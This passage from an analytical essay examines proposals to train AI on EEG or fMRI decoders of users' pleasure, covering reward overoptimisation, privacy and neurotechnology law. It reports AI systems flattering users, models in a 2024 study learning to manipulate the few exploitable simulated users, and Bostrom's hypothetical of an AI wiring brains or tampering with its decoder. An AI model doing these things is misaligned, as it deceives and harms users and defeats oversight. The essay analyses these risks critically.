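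A decoder of pleasure would therefore probably reward flattery, and it might do so more reliably than a thumbs-up button. A user who notices that a chatbot is flattering her can enjoy the compliment and still press thumbs-down. A recording of her pleasure would leave out the reservations behind that rating.

Making the flattery less warm would not help. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers made the tone of the advice more neutral without changing its content, and the effects on people's judgement stayed the same. The effects came from telling people that they had acted well. If that is also what people enjoy, a developer cannot remove the harmful part of the answer and keep the pleasure.

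The argument for training on pleasure works when people want something without liking it, but fails when they like something that is bad for them.

### What optimisation does to an imperfect signal

Even a developer who only wanted to please people would have to work with an inaccurate decoder. Suppose she generates many answers, keeps the one with the highest decoded pleasure, and trains the system to produce more like it. If decoded and felt pleasure are both normally distributed across answers, with correlation r, then:

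average gain in feeling = r × average gain on the decoder

If a decoder scores 100 answers, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the decoder's scores correlate with felt pleasure at r = 0.28, the correlation Willems and colleagues found for relief, the chosen answer gives about 0.7 standard deviations more pleasure than the average answer. Choosing by felt pleasure would have gained about 2.5 standard deviations.

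As long as the formula holds, a larger search always helps a little. But the formula assumes that the relation between decoded score and feeling is the same for extreme answers as for ordinary ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers gets a decoded score of 6 but feels worse than average, at −1.

| Answers compared | Decoded gain, no misleading answers | Felt gain, no misleading answers | Decoded gain, some misleading | Felt gain, some misleading |
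|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 5.0 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.08 | 6.0 | −1.00 |

When the developer chooses from 1,000 answers, users feel worse than they would with a randomly picked answer, even though the decoder's score is higher than ever. If the misleading answers felt average instead of unpleasant, the gain over a random pick would shrink to zero. Testing the decoder beforehand would hardly reveal the danger, because the misleading answers are so rare that they lower the overall correlation only from 0.28 to 0.27.

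Scalp electrodes pick up activity in the face muscles as well as the brain, so an EEG decoder might respond to text that makes readers raise their eyebrows. The fMRI signature for reward also responds to faces, so an image generator trained on it might fill its pictures with faces.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for the human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and selected answers with the small ones. As the selection became stricter, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, a simple formula fitted the results:

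gain on the large model = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally produce, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α / (2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models could withstand more selection.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or by using the standard RLHF penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. But Gao and colleagues needed the large model's score to find the right place to stop. A developer who trains on decoded pleasure would need a better measure of pleasure than her decoder to know when to stop, and if she had one, she would presumably train on it instead.

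Donoso's idea of predicting the brain signal with a learned model would add another source of error. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the decoded signal, which correlates at 0.28 with feeling, and the errors are unrelated, then the predictions correlate with feeling at only 0.14. The best of 100 answers would then gain about 0.35, and the system could find answers that exploit errors in either the decoder or the predictor.

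Training on user feedback can also teach a model to target the users whose feedback is misleading. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A developer who looked only at average results could easily miss this.

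### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their source of reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in a 2008 chapter that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people may learn a category that fits all the pictures but includes things its engineers never intended. A powerful enough machine, he argued, might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, each of which fits that category.

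Hibbard thought this unfair. He answered that by the time anyone could build such a machine, engineers could also build a recogniser better than any human observer, and people are not fooled by tiny drawings. Yudkowsky responded that the machine might understand the difference perfectly well, but this would not matter if the category it was rewarded for still included the drawings.

Gao and colleagues' results give each of them some support. Better recognisers hold up for longer, as Hibbard expected, but in those experiments enough selection still led away from the real goal. A decoder of brain activity would be harder to fool with a drawing than a camera would, because the decoder would at least need a brain to record from.

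In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that pursues the goal of making people happy by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. If the stimulation really produced intense pleasure, even a perfect decoder would give it the highest score, so better measurement would not prevent this. With an imperfect decoder the result could be worse, because the system might create endless craving, as Berridge believes Heath's electrodes did in patient B-19, and the decoder might score it as intense pleasure. The system might also change the decoder's output directly, without doing anything to people.

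A chatbot that can only write text cannot implant electrodes, so this concern doesn't count against a small experiment with EEG headsets. It applies to systems that can act in the world and plan far ahead. A milder version of the problem could arise much sooner if a system learned to lower people's standards or make them dependent on it because that made them easier to please.

A developer could forbid interference with the brain, but would then need a rule to distinguish it from ordinary influences such as music or a good argument. She could instead count only pleasures the person had agreed to in advance. That might work, but it would make the person's choices the standard again. Some hedonists might accept the electrodes if the pleasure were real and lasting, but anyone who would refuse the experience machine has a reason to object.

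### What a pleasure signal leaves out

A patient may enjoy hearing that a lump is harmless, whether or not it is. Her pleasure contains no information about the lump, so a trainer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the true answer. Pleasure and accuracy can even conflict. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A pleasure signal would probably encourage warmth, although warmth is a property of the text and not a measure of the reader's pleasure.

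Training a model to disagree more often would not solve this, because users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers. A trainer needs to know whether a user's correction is true to distinguish a good correction from mere pressure.

The signal also comes only from the person wearing the headset. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in a quarrel less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. The advice would affect that person, but they would contribute nothing to the training signal. Even a hedonist should object, since most hedonists who care about the general good count everyone's pleasure.

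A signal recorded during a conversation also misses the later effects of an answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to shout at his brother. A flattering answer gives him 2 units of pleasure that evening, but the quarrel then lasts another 30 days and lowers his pleasure by 0.2 units a day, so his total is 2 − 6 = −4. An answer that urged him to apologise might lower his pleasure by 1 unit that evening and end the quarrel, for a total of −1. The signal would be 3 units higher for the flattering answer, although that answer leaves him 3 units worse off overall.

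OpenAI described a similar mistake after the GPT-4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes its first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Recording for longer could in principle include the whole quarrel in Edgeworth's area under the curve, but the man would have to wear a headset for a month, and the developer would have to work out how much of his bad mood came from one answer. It would be much easier to ask him a few weeks later whether the advice had been good.

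### Checks and mixed signals

A more modest proposal is to train the system on something else and use brain data only to check it. If nobody uses the decoder to select answers, the system has no tendency to find answers that mislead the decoder, so the decoder should stay about as accurate as it was in testing.

Such a check would need a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users enjoy a new version more than the old one. With a correlation of 0.28, a difference in feeling produces a decoded difference only 28 per cent as large, against the same amount of noise. She would need about 13 times as many readings (1 / 0.28²) to detect it as well as she could with a perfect measure of pleasure. Cheap headsets make that possible, but asking users a short question about their enjoyment might be cheaper and more accurate.

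The check would be most useful for finding compulsive use. If a new version of a feed increases viewing time by a third but decoded enjoyment falls, the developer has a reason to investigate. The check would probably not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the model, so a measure of their pleasure would most likely have been favourable too. Experts gave the warning, based on their own judgement. OpenAI says it now gives such judgements more weight and tests for sycophancy before a release.

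Brain data can also shape a released model that was never trained on it. If a team builds 100 versions and releases the one with the highest decoded enjoyment, it has selected on the decoder as strongly as in the earlier example. Choosing between two versions is much safer, since the better one scores, on average, only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

Other proposals, including Donoso's, would train on the brain signal as one reward among several. OpenAI's experience suggests that this can still produce sycophancy. Thumbs-up data was only one of the signals it used, and each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. Combining rewards protects against sycophancy only if the signals that oppose it, such as accuracy checks, keep enough weight.

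Some ways of using brain data in a mixture of training signals do not make pleasure the goal. Donoso suggests giving more weight to ratings that people seem sure of, but this could make flattery worse, because sycophantic answers leave people more certain that they are right. Another option is to count signs of distress against an answer. This might catch cruelty that a user is too embarrassed to report, but it would also teach a medical chatbot to avoid giving bad news.

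The case for training AI on brain measures of pleasure is strongest for people who cannot speak or press a button, like the intended users of Zhang and colleagues' picture system. Each person's signals would adjust their own device rather than a product used by millions of people, and their carers could watch for mistakes.

### Consent and mental privacy

Unlike someone who rates an answer, someone who wears a headset does not know what she has told the company, because the recording includes reactions she did not choose to express and may not have noticed. Donoso writes that brain data comes before voluntary actions and could predict them, so using it would require strong protection for freedom of thought. He wants stricter consent procedures than those for ordinary training data, and clear rules on privacy, security and ownership.

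He also sees it as an advantage that scientists may one day extract new signals from existing recordings, but this gives the people recorded a reason to worry. A volunteer who agrees in 2026 to let a company decode her satisfaction cannot know what a better decoder will extract from the same recording in 2036. She could ask the company to delete the recording, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

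Donoso thinks chatbots might eventually read their users' brain signals during conversations and adapt the length, tone or difficulty of their answers. Those signals could then become new training data. Users would find it hard to refuse if the headset that records the signals were required for a job or came with a popular game.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding. It calls for explicit consent and for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought. It warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children and young people.

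Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not pain or tiredness. A company in Europe that decoded enjoyment from the EEG of people it paid to rate a chatbot would therefore probably break the law, unless an exemption for scientific research applied. The ban does not cover a customer who wears an EEG headset at home, although European data protection law does.

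In the United States, legal protection of neural data depends on the state. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, and a company that decodes pleasure may not need to identify anyone. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes information inferred from non-neural data. If a company trained a model on volunteers' brain recordings and used it to predict other people's pleasure from what they typed, those predictions would apparently not count as neural data in California.
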